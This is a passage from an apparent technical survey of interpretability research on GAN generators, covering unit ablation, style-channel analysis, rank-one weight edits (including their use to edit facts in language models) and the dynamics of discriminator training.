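This measure combines tests of whether the units are enough to produce a tree and whether they are necessary for one, which patching in both directions would keep separate. A set of units could score well because inserting it adds many trees, even if ablating it removes few. For most objects, Bau and colleagues reported the ablation results on their own, which is more informative.

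Since objects tend to depend on several units, the researchers needed the best set, and trying every set was out of the question. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. They gave each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and intervened on all the units partially:

$$x'_{\text{off}}=f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big),\qquad x'_{\text{on}}=f\big(\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big),$$

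where $r$ holds the layer's normal activations at the chosen positions, $k$ holds the insertion constants, $f$ is the rest of the generator, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. A unit with a weight of 0.7 keeps 30% of its normal activation in the first image, and in the second it gets a mixture of 70% constant and 30% normal activation. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the picture, so the search can use gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks in the first place. It minimises

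$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\|\alpha\|_2,$$

where the second term penalises large weights and so favours interventions that involve few units. The weights start in proportion to the IoU scores. Afterwards the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights and force only those fully on or off. This is far cheaper than testing every set, but the 20 largest weights are not guaranteed to be the best 20 units, since the search adjusts each weight while hundreds of other units are also partly changed.

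Turning off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a conference-room generator removed most of the people from the generated scenes. Turning off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows. The same method made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely removed them completely. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as chairs were to remove from conference rooms. Sometimes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced them.

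Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to include it almost every time. A conference room nearly always has chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. A simpler explanation is that the generator spreads its most common objects over more units, so turning off 20 is not enough to remove them. Both could be true, but turning off 40 or 80 chair units would help distinguish them, if the rest of the room stayed intact.

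The 2020 paper provides the clearest measurement. It ranked the units of a church generator by their IoU for trees, without optimising any weights. Ablating the top 20 removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 images and left other objects, such as buildings, unchanged. This is strong causal evidence that the 20 units help draw trees, but the generator still drew nearly half of the tree pixels without them.

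Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator computes more of the building than it shows. But the ablation also changes the input to the later layers, which might fill the gap with a wall that the generator had not computed before. One could check whether wall and window units were already active where the tree was before the ablation.

### When several units can do the same job

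Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matched parts of windows. Its peak activation alone predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows without activating this unit, presumably using other units instead. Ablating unit 314 would remove nothing from those images, even though it might be essential in others.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, dealt with this kind of redundancy by ablating units in many different combinations. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Take the $n$ units in a random order and add them one by one to a generator in which all are ablated. A unit's contribution is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all orders:

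$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$, and $V$ is the output. If either of two units can draw a tree of 100 pixels, ablating one at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them 50, because each comes first in half of the orders. Dixit and colleagues let $V$ be the whole image, so that every unit gets a map of its contribution to each pixel. They estimated these maps from a sample of orders, since no computer could go through them all.

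They applied the method to 1,987 units in a small GAN that draws faces, and grouped units with similar contributions. Removing a group for brown hair turned the hair blond, and removing one for blond hair turned it brown. Removing a group for teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. When they removed the groups for eyes and teeth together, the mouth closed as before, but a dark shape appeared around the eyes. They attributed the realistic substitutions to adversarial training, but didn't compare the GAN with a generator trained in another way.

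Units in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and the three units in the last layer supplied red, green and blue. The first-layer result is consistent with the near absence of object units in the first layer of the living-room generator, because an early unit can affect a whole object without having an activation map that lines up with it, and an IoU score would not detect such a unit. The Shapley value also has a weakness. On average, half of the units are missing when a given unit is added, so much of the evidence comes from badly damaged generators with off-distribution activations. Dixit and colleagues also note that their method shows what each unit does but not how.

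### Units behind visible defects

Bau and colleagues also used ablation to repair a generator. In about ten minutes, they looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and flagged 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts (unnatural patches and distortions). They measured the effect of the repair with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented inside a classifier. A lower FID is better.

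Ablating the 20 flagged units reduced FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so setting 20 units to zero doesn't in itself change the score. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random units. The test used 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the flagged units, so the improvement across all the generator's images is probably smaller. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report different figures in *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same research. There, FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11 and raters preferred the repaired image 79.0% of the time.

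An automatic version replaced the human judgement with an FID for each unit, computed on the images that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst FID were also among the 20 that people had flagged. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this FID method on three Progressive GANs and compared it with their own. For their method, they labelled 2,000 images as normal or defective, trained a classifier on them, and located the regions that led it to classify an image as defective. They then chose the units whose maps overlapped most with those regions as candidates for ablation. The table shows FID for 1,000 defective images before and after each treatment.

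| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablating random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablating units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablating units chosen with the classifier | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Weakening such units in successive layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

On faces, ablating the units with the worst FID did more harm than ablating random ones. Random ablation was harmful in all three generators, unlike in the original test, perhaps because Tousi and colleagues ablated 20% of a layer's units, while Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units. Tousi and colleagues also found that several units share each type of artifact. One texture error remained after they ablated the top 20 units on either list, but disappeared when they ablated 15 related units chosen by hand.

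The best treatment worked through successive layers and only weakened the units. It multiplied each unit's activation by $0.9\,(1-d)$, where $d$ is the unit's normalised overlap with defective regions, so a unit with $d=0.5$ kept 45% of its activation. Because treating successive layers worked best, the causes of a defect seem to be spread over several layers. Some faces lost their glasses along with the defect, so the units did not produce only defects.

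Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, used neither labels nor a classifier to find units that contribute to defects. They had noticed that neurons active in defective regions tend to be active only for a narrow range of random inputs, whereas neurons that draw normal features, such as a mouth, stay active over a wide range. They varied the input numbers one at a time, measured how sharply each neuron's activation fell, and ablated the units with the sharpest peaks. A realism score rose in five of the seven generators they tried but fell in the Progressive GANs for bedrooms and churches, where the defects were severe. Ablation in these studies shows that certain units contribute to defects, but none of the studies traced the earlier activations that trigger those units.

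### Concepts outside the segmentation model's vocabulary

The object results also depend on a second network, the segmentation model. In *GAN Dissection* it could label 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. To find more parts, the researchers also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. A unit that draws anything else gets no label. The causal measure has the same limit because it counts only pixels with the chosen label.

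Bau and colleagues compared automatic labels with human descriptions for 512 units of a generator of living-room images. People described what each unit's most activating images had in common, and for 201 units at least half of them used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these 201 units, and raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. One of the 47 units without a confident label was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation model had no category. People can also misjudge a unit from its top images. One unit seemed to respond to sofas in its top 20 images, but over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

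Unrealistic images can lead the segmentation model to mislabel units. In an older bedroom generator, it labeled units for distorted patches as units for sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed most of these false labels by excluding units whose images had a high FID.

A free description can cover more than a fixed list of labels. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes a phrase for each unit. It takes the 15 images that activate the unit most, with the active regions marked, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises

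$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),$$

where $E$ is the set of marked images. The first term favours phrases that a person would use for these regions, and the second penalises phrases that would fit almost any unit. People had described about 20,000 units to train the system, including 8,736 from two versions of a GAN named BigGAN. Its agreement with human descriptions of BigGAN units was 0.34 when it had learned only from classifiers, and about 0.5 when it had learned from other units of the same generator. Descriptions learned on classifiers thus carry over only partly to generators. They are also purely correlational, and someone would still have to ablate the units.

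Interventions on units don't require labels. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) generated two images, copied one unit's activations from the second run into the first, and recorded how much each pixel changed. This is activation patching with the whole image as the output. They averaged the changes over many pairs to map each unit's influence, then grouped units with similar maps. In simple face generators, this produced three groups, for background, face and hair. Copying one group's activations could transfer one person's facial features, for example, while leaving the other person's hair unchanged.

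The generator itself produces the copied values, whereas a large artificial value can saturate later neurons, as Besserve and colleagues warn. But a copied group may still form a combination with the remaining activations that never occurs naturally. In BEGAN, a deeper face generator, patching one layer had little visible effect, so the researchers had to patch groups in two successive layers at once. The result is causal evidence about the pair of groups, but because the patch also overwrites the second group, it does not show how the first would have influenced the second.

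In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) questioned whether single units are the right components. They enlarged the maps of all units in all layers, stacked them, and trained a linear model to predict each pixel's label. The model assigns each object a direction, which is a fixed weighting of all the units, and labels each pixel with the object whose weighted sum is largest. In most generators it came within 3.5% of more complex, nonlinear models, and with 16 labelled images it reached 88.1% of its fully trained performance. This is evidence only of what one can read from the activations. But if the later layers also use such directions, each unit would carry only part of the signal, which would explain why so many trees remain after ablating 20 units.

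### Doors on buildings and in the sky

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tried to insert doors into generated images by forcing on 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator, at a single position of the 8×8 map. This usually produced a door on a building, especially at a window or a patch of brick. The units got the same values each time, but the door's size, style and orientation suited the wall around it. In the sky or on a tree, nothing appeared. Bau and colleagues (2020) repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images and again found it easy to add doors to buildings and nearly impossible to add them to trees or sky.

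To trace the signal, the researchers measured how much the insertion changed the activations in each later layer, relative to each unit's usual level. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, just before the final colours, it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. So something between layers 4 and 14 processes the same 20 values differently depending on what surrounds them. Bau and colleagues said they couldn't explain this, and their open questions included why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal.

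Barez and colleagues distinguish the analysis of features, which describes them in isolation, from a circuit, which makes explicit how components causally interact. The door units are causal, since forcing them on produces doors, but the analysis doesn't show how they interact with their surroundings. The per-layer measurement averages over all the units in a layer, so it doesn't identify which units receive the door signal or through which weights.

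Several different wirings would give the same results. Suppose that a later unit adds the door signal to a wall signal, each with a weight of 1, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the total is negative. A door on a wall gives 0.5 and a door in the sky gives zero. Nothing suppresses the door in this wiring; the wall signal is missing. Alternatively, the later unit might respond to the door signal alone but have a strong negative weight from sky and tree units. Those units would then suppress the door, and ablating the sky units should let it through, whereas the same ablation would change nothing in the first wiring. A third possibility is that door and sky activations together form a combination outside the training distribution, and the later layers have learned no particular response to it.

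To choose between these accounts, a researcher would have to read the weights between the fourth layer and the next ones, as Olah and colleagues did for curves in their work. Path patching could then test the connections by sending the inserted door signal to one later unit at a time, on walls and in the sky. Later work that edits a generator's weights comes closer to this level of detail, but the door experiment does not examine the connections between units.

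In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) copied the activations of every unit at one position to other positions, instead of forcing 20 units on. They say this can paint a structure into any context, including those where sets of units fail. If this also holds for the church generator, the other 492 units at a position in the sky, which still carry the activations for sky, probably do more to block a door there than the neighbouring positions do. But they didn't repeat the door experiment on that generator, and their detailed demonstration used a GAN that draws tissue samples for cancer research. They also found that in StyleGAN2, a later design than the Progressive GAN, what a copied set of activations draws depends partly on further inputs that enter after the painted layer.

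## Style channels and weight edits in GAN generators

StyleGAN2's further inputs after the painted layer are its styles, numbers that set how strongly each unit contributes in each layer. A Progressive GAN receives its random numbers only at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which removes that input and starts every image from the same learned 4×4 grid of 512 units. A separate network turns the list of random numbers, $z$, into another list of 512 numbers, $w$, and each of the generator's 18 layers converts $w$ into its own styles.

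In this first version, each unit $i$ gets two style values per layer, a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$. They change its activation map $x_i$ to

$$y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+y_{b,i},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a map has a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2 and an activation of 7 at some position. With a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.5, the 7 becomes 1.5 × 2 + 0.5, or 3.5. If an earlier change had doubled the whole map, the mean and standard deviation would have doubled as well, and the result would still be 3.5. Karras and colleagues concluded that each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it.

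This override applies only to a map's overall level and spread. If an earlier style changes where activation is high in the map, the normalisation preserves that change. An edit to one layer's styles can therefore affect everything after that layer, but the experimenter knows exactly where the edit entered.

Karras and colleagues used this to mix images by copying the styles of some layers from one face to another, which is a form of activation patching. Styles from the layers with 4×4 and 8×8 grids transferred pose, face shape and glasses. Those from the 16×16 and 32×32 layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers transferred mainly colours and fine texture. Such mixing would normally risk off-distribution activations, but Karras and colleagues had also trained the generator on mixtures. Without that training, mixing two sets of styles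 worsened FID from 4.42 to 8.22. When 90% of training images were mixtures, FID rose only from 4.40 to 5.11.

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) found a similar order by applying an image's styles one layer at a time, starting from the first, while keeping the remaining layers at their average style. Position and rotation appeared first, then parts of the face, then colour. These experiments show what each group of layers influences, but they don't distinguish the effects of individual units within a layer.

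### Single style channels

StyleGAN2, which *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced, has a single style value $s_i$ for each unit and applies it to the weights that read from that unit:

$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk},\qquad w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $i$ is the unit that supplies the activation, $j$ is the unit that receives it, $k$ is a position in the filter, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Setting $s_i$ to zero ablates unit $i$ for that convolution. A style channel therefore gives the same kind of control as the interventions in *GAN Dissection*, but the control is continuous rather than on/off.

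The second step makes the styles slightly dependent on each other. If a unit reads from two others with weights of 3 and 4, the normalised weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first style changes them to about 0.83 and 0.55, so the second input loses influence even though its own style hasn't changed.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied these channels one by one. A StyleGAN2 that makes images 1,024 pixels wide has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 act on activation maps and 3,040 on the steps that convert maps to colours. They first compared how cleanly $z$, $w$ and the style channels separate the attributes of a face. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and trained models to predict the attributes from each set of numbers. They measured disentanglement, which is high if each number helps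 to predict only one attribute, and completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on only one number.

| Numbers used for prediction | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random input $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate list $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In a separate test on other images, the style channels also scored higher than a version of $w$ that can differ from layer to layer. These scores are correlational. All the style values in an image come from the same $w$, so a channel could predict grey hair only because it varies with the channel that produces grey hair.

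To find out what each channel does, Wu and colleagues computed how much every part of an image would change if the channel changed slightly. For each region that a segmentation model had marked, such as the hair, they took the most affected area of the same size and measured the overlap. A channel counted as locally active if, across 1,000 images, the same region had the largest overlap in most of them and no other region did so more than half as often. This method matches regions to the places that a channel affects, whereas *GAN Dissection* matched objects to the places where a unit is active.

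Wu and colleagues found 1,871 locally active channels in the face generator, about 31% of those that act on activation maps. Over a third of them affected clothes and about a fifth affected hair. The car generator had 913 and the bedroom generator 421, and nearly all were in the middle layers. None of the channels for colour conversion was locally active. For each region of the face, they judged between four and ten of the ten most localised channels to have a meaningful effect. Separate channels for the ear controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

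In a second search, the researchers started from 26 attributes. For each one, they took 1,000 strong examples and ranked channels by how far their average value in those examples differed from their average across all faces, relative to how much they varied among the examples. They then changed the top 30 channels and inspected the results. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute on its own. Grey hair had one such channel, while bangs had several, each for a different style. The other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had no clean single-channel control.

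This is causal evidence about individual components. But a style value scales the whole activation map by the same amount, so it can't determine where the hair is. That information must be in the map itself, and Wu and colleagues did not trace how the earlier layers compute the map.

Changing one channel alone also produces unusual inputs. In a normal image, 512 numbers determine all 9,088 style values, so the values cannot vary freely. Wu and colleagues saw the effect of this when reproducing real photographs. Optimising the style values directly gave the closest match, but later edits looked the least natural. Optimising $w$ gave the worst match and the most natural edits.

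### Directions without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for controls without any labels or segmentation model. They sampled many values of $w$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the samples vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

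$$w'=w+Vx,$$

where the entries of $x$ work like slider settings. For BigGAN, which has no $w$, they analysed the activations of an early layer and used regression to find matching directions in the random input.

In all the generators tested, only the first 20 components produced large changes in viewpoint and geometry. In a cat generator, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat's appearance varied. Fixing eight random directions instead kept almost nothing constant.

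A component that accounts for much of the variation can still mix several concepts. The second component for faces mixed head rotation with gender, but Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying it only to the first three layers. Making a car sportier also put an open road in the background, probably because advertisers photograph sports cars that way. People also have to look at each direction and name it. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes many GANSpace directions as still entangled and uses controls for diffusion models instead.

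Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They adjusted the edits until a classifier registered the same change in the target attribute, then measured how much other attributes changed. Single style channels caused the smallest side effects, even compared with InterFaceGAN, which needs more than 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples for each direction. Three attributes are a small sample, but the result fits the design of the generator, since a direction in $w$ usually changes every channel in every layer it reaches. However, a moderate change to $w$ moves the styles together as the generator normally would, so it is less likely than a single-channel edit to cause off-distribution activations.

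The effects of some GANSpace edits depended on what else was in the image. The wrinkle direction aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face, much as the door units had no effect in the sky. Some computation after the edited input must treat the two faces differently, but principal components of $w$ cannot show where it happens.

### Changing a rule in the weights

Style edits change a generator's inputs without changing its weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited the weights so that one change would apply to every image the generator makes afterwards. They treated a convolutional layer as a memory that maps keys to values. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of an attention head.) A key $k$ is the list of activations at one position before the layer, and a value $v$ is the small pattern of activations that the layer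 produces around that position. For a layer with 512 input units, 256 output units and a 3×3 filter, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 9, or 2,304. If the weights are arranged as a matrix $W$, then $v\approx Wk$.

If all the keys were at right angles to each other, the matrix could store each pair without disturbing the rest. Real keys overlap, so the best it can do is to keep the total squared error small. To store a new pair $k_*\to v_*$, the researchers look for the matrix that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible. The solution is

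$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $W_0$ holds the old weights and $C=KK^T$ summarises how the old keys, the columns of $K$, are distributed. The update has rank one, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The update is low-rank by design, so its small rank is no evidence that the generator stores the rule in a single direction.

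The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces how much the edit changes the outputs for common keys. Suppose there are two units, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first unit is usually far more active, and the new key is (1, 1). The simplest update without $C^{-1}$ would give the common key (1, 0) half of the change meant for the new key, but adding $C^{-1}$ cuts this to about 1%. The rare key (0, 1) then gets 99% of the change, which does little harm if such keys rarely occur.

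A real layer also contains nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and found $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. Larger edits use several directions at once.

One edit replaces the domes of generated churches with pointed spires. The user copies a spire from one generated image, pastes it over a dome in another, and marks similar places in a few more images to show where the change should apply. The activations of the copied spire supply the new value, and the marked places determine the directions of the update. The update has rank ten and changes only the generator's seventh convolutional layer. The table compares this edit with alternatives on 10,000 images. The last column uses LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, on the parts of the image outside the dome.

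| Method | Dome pixels changed | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank update of one layer | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Unrestricted update of one layer | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Retraining all weights on the edited examples | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Copying pixels to matching places | 70.0% | 0.08 |

The restricted update made more of the intended change and fewer unintended ones. But a dome pixel counted as changed if the segmentation model now labelled it "building", so the score does not measure whether the new shape was a spire. The edit also reduced realism somewhat, since raters preferred the unmodified image 63.8% of the time. Turning domes into trees was harder, and the same method changed only 48.7% of dome pixels.

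Bau and colleagues also compared weight edits with unit ablation. The generator had learned to produce watermarks from stock photographs. Among 1,000 church images it generated, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Ablating 30 units removed all the middle watermarks and left six at the bottom. Ablating 60 left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one weight update removed every watermark, even though its training target was an image cleaned by the 30-unit ablation. This suggests that the watermark depends on a combination of units that also contribute to other parts of the image, so ablating whole units removes those contributions too.

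The most interesting edit for circuit analysis changes the relationship between two distant parts of an image. A Progressive GAN that generates kitchens adds reflections to shiny tables when an experimenter adds windows to the wall. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens with and without windows, marked the reflections, and optimised a rank-one weight update to swap the bright and dim versions. In the edited generator, adding windows made the table darker. They showed this in example images but did not measure how often the edit works.

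The generator must therefore carry some information from the window to the table, and a small change in one layer can reverse its effect. But the researchers chose the sixth layer because it gave the lowest error when they tried the update in each layer separately. To recommend layers for editing in general, they checked whether a small patch of activations draws the same thing alone as it does in the full image. Both criteria identify layers that are easy to edit, but they don't test whether the generator links windows to reflections in the chosen layer.

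### From church towers to facts

Two years later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the same update to change facts in a language model, and credited the GAN work for it. The edited matrix belongs to a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, they used the layer's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts, as the key. The value was an output they optimised until the model completed a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Paris". No nonlinear step follows this matrix within the layer, so the formula gives the new weights directly. On a test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

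Unlike the GAN study, Meng and colleagues also looked for where the fact was stored before editing it. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They add noise to the subject's name to make the right answer less likely, then restore one internal state at a time from a run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which is where they made their edits.

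Researchers have since applied the update to language models of other designs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, applies it to Mamba, which is not a transformer. Researchers also later adapted causal tracing from language models to text-to-image diffusion models.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predict where an edit will succeed, in a test on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. This weakens the case for treating successful edits as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts are stored, because edits should then work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained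 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The second comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because edits scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But edits that work in almost every layer also reveal little about mechanism, since success in one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of editing that closely matched the tracing procedure. Its success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

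The same caution applies to GANs. In a Progressive GAN, everything that determines the picture passes through every layer, so a weight edit at any of several layers could replace a dome with a spire, regardless of which layer's computation first led to the dome. To look for that layer, a researcher could patch activations between churches with and without domes, one layer at a time, then repeat the weight edit in each layer and compare how the two effects vary across layers. Even a close match would only identify a layer and not the circuit that produces the dome.

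### The search for connections between layers

Searches found only one study since 2023 that traces connections between the layers of a GAN generator, and its evidence is weak.

In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025) trained a GAN on photographs of faces and built a graph whose nodes are the generator's units. Each unit has a gradient-based importance score for a chosen class. An edge joins two units in neighbouring layers if a small change in the first would change the second's score by more than a threshold. They report that in well-formed faces, three to five units in the final block collect information about skin tone and facial structure from earlier layers. In faces where the generator confused race with lighting, they report a shortcut from early texture units directly to the output for a demographic attribute.

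An edge in this graph is a gradient above a threshold, so it is a candidate connection. In their causal test, Mohammad and Bayazıt shift some of the generator's random inputs and measure the change in the image. The effects were above 0.34 for the supposed shortcuts and below 0.05 for other units. But shifting an input changes activations throughout the generator, so the test can't show that the signal travelled along a particular edge. They did not cut any edges or patch one unit's signal into another.

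The shortcut is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, because it skips several layers and the definition allows edges only between neighbouring ones. The main text includes no picture of a graph that readers could use to check it. The results also list FID, a measure of image quality, for two text datasets. The full training method reduced differences between demographic groups from 0.070 to 0.041 on the paper's measure, but it combined several components, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the edges are real.

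StyleGAN2 would be a good model for improving on the door experiment, because Wu and colleagues have already found channels in it with narrow, visible effects. A researcher could start with the channel for an earring and trace its signal through the later layers by path patching and reading the weights. The door experiment still lacks this analysis.

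## The discriminator and its effect on what the generator learns

Because a GAN generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, an explanation of why it has units for trees is incomplete without the network that pushed it to draw them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this kind of training as a game in which the two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

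$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that image $x$ is real. The first term averages over real images, and the second over images that the generator $G$ makes from random numbers $z$. Training changes the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

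### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

Suppose the generator stops changing. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be how common an image is among real images and $p_G(x)$ how common it is among generated ones. The image then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible score:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

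The discriminator's best score for an image depends only on how often that image occurs in the real data and in the generator's output. Suppose half the real images are plain red and half are plain blue. If the generator makes red 90% of the time and blue 10%, the best score for red is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and the best score for blue is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If the generator switches to making blue 90% of the time, the two scores swap.

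| Generator's output | Best score for red | Best score for blue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% red, 10% blue | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 50% red, 50% blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% red, 90% blue | 0.83 | 0.36 |

No image in this example looks fake, and red scores badly in the first row only because the generator produces too much of it. A circuit traced in the discriminator at that point would treat red as a sign of a generated image, while one traced after the switch would treat it as a sign of a real one. Each would correctly describe the discriminator at the point in training when it was traced.

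The middle row shows the ideal end point, where the generator matches the real images exactly and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, point out that such a discriminator doesn't need to retain meaningful features, because its output doesn't depend on the image.

### A moving target

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's output converges to the real distribution if the discriminator reaches its best state at every step and both networks have enough capacity. Reaching that state each time would take far too much computation, so engineers alternate between a few updates of the discriminator and one of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one update of each.

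This alternation can cycle. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by making only the image with the highest score. In the colour example, it would make only blue images. The best discriminator would then give blue 0.33 and red 1, so the generator would do best by switching to all red. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed this kind of cycle in a small GAN whose training data formed eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. When they computed each generator update as if the discriminator had already responded with ten updates, the generator's outputs quickly spread over all eight clusters.

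A discriminator that adapts to the latest generated images may lose what it learned from earlier ones. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes every change in the generator as a new task for the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) adds that once the discriminator has forgotten old generated images, the generator can make them again. The same discriminator circuit might then form, disappear and form again.

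Chen and colleagues measured this kind of information loss in a discriminator trained on ImageNet. Every 100,000 training steps, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict an image's class from the discriminator's last layer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell after 500,000 steps. Many of their training runs also broke down at about that point, so the discriminator may have lost the information because it was no longer useful for its task or because training had failed. A simpler experiment without a generator supports the first explanation. They trained a classifier to recognise one CIFAR-10 class at a time and switched classes every 1,000 steps. Accuracy dropped sharply at each switch, and the classifier did no better on its second pass through the ten classes than on its first.

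### Why the finished networks are hard to connect

During training, each generated image goes straight into the discriminator, so the two networks briefly form one graph. In practice the generator usually learns by raising $\log D(G(z))$, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended because it gives a stronger signal while the generator is still poor. Its weights $\theta$ then change according to

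$$\frac{\partial \log D(G(z))}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\log D(x)}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial\theta},\qquad x=G(z).$$

The first factor lists how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and it is the only thing the generator receives from the discriminator.

After training, the generator runs without the discriminator. Ablating a discriminator unit then doesn't change the generated image, and patching activations in the generator doesn't affect the discriminator. Engineers usually discard the discriminator, but *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) reports reusing one trained on outlines of objects to detect and correct another network's mistakes in drawing such outlines.

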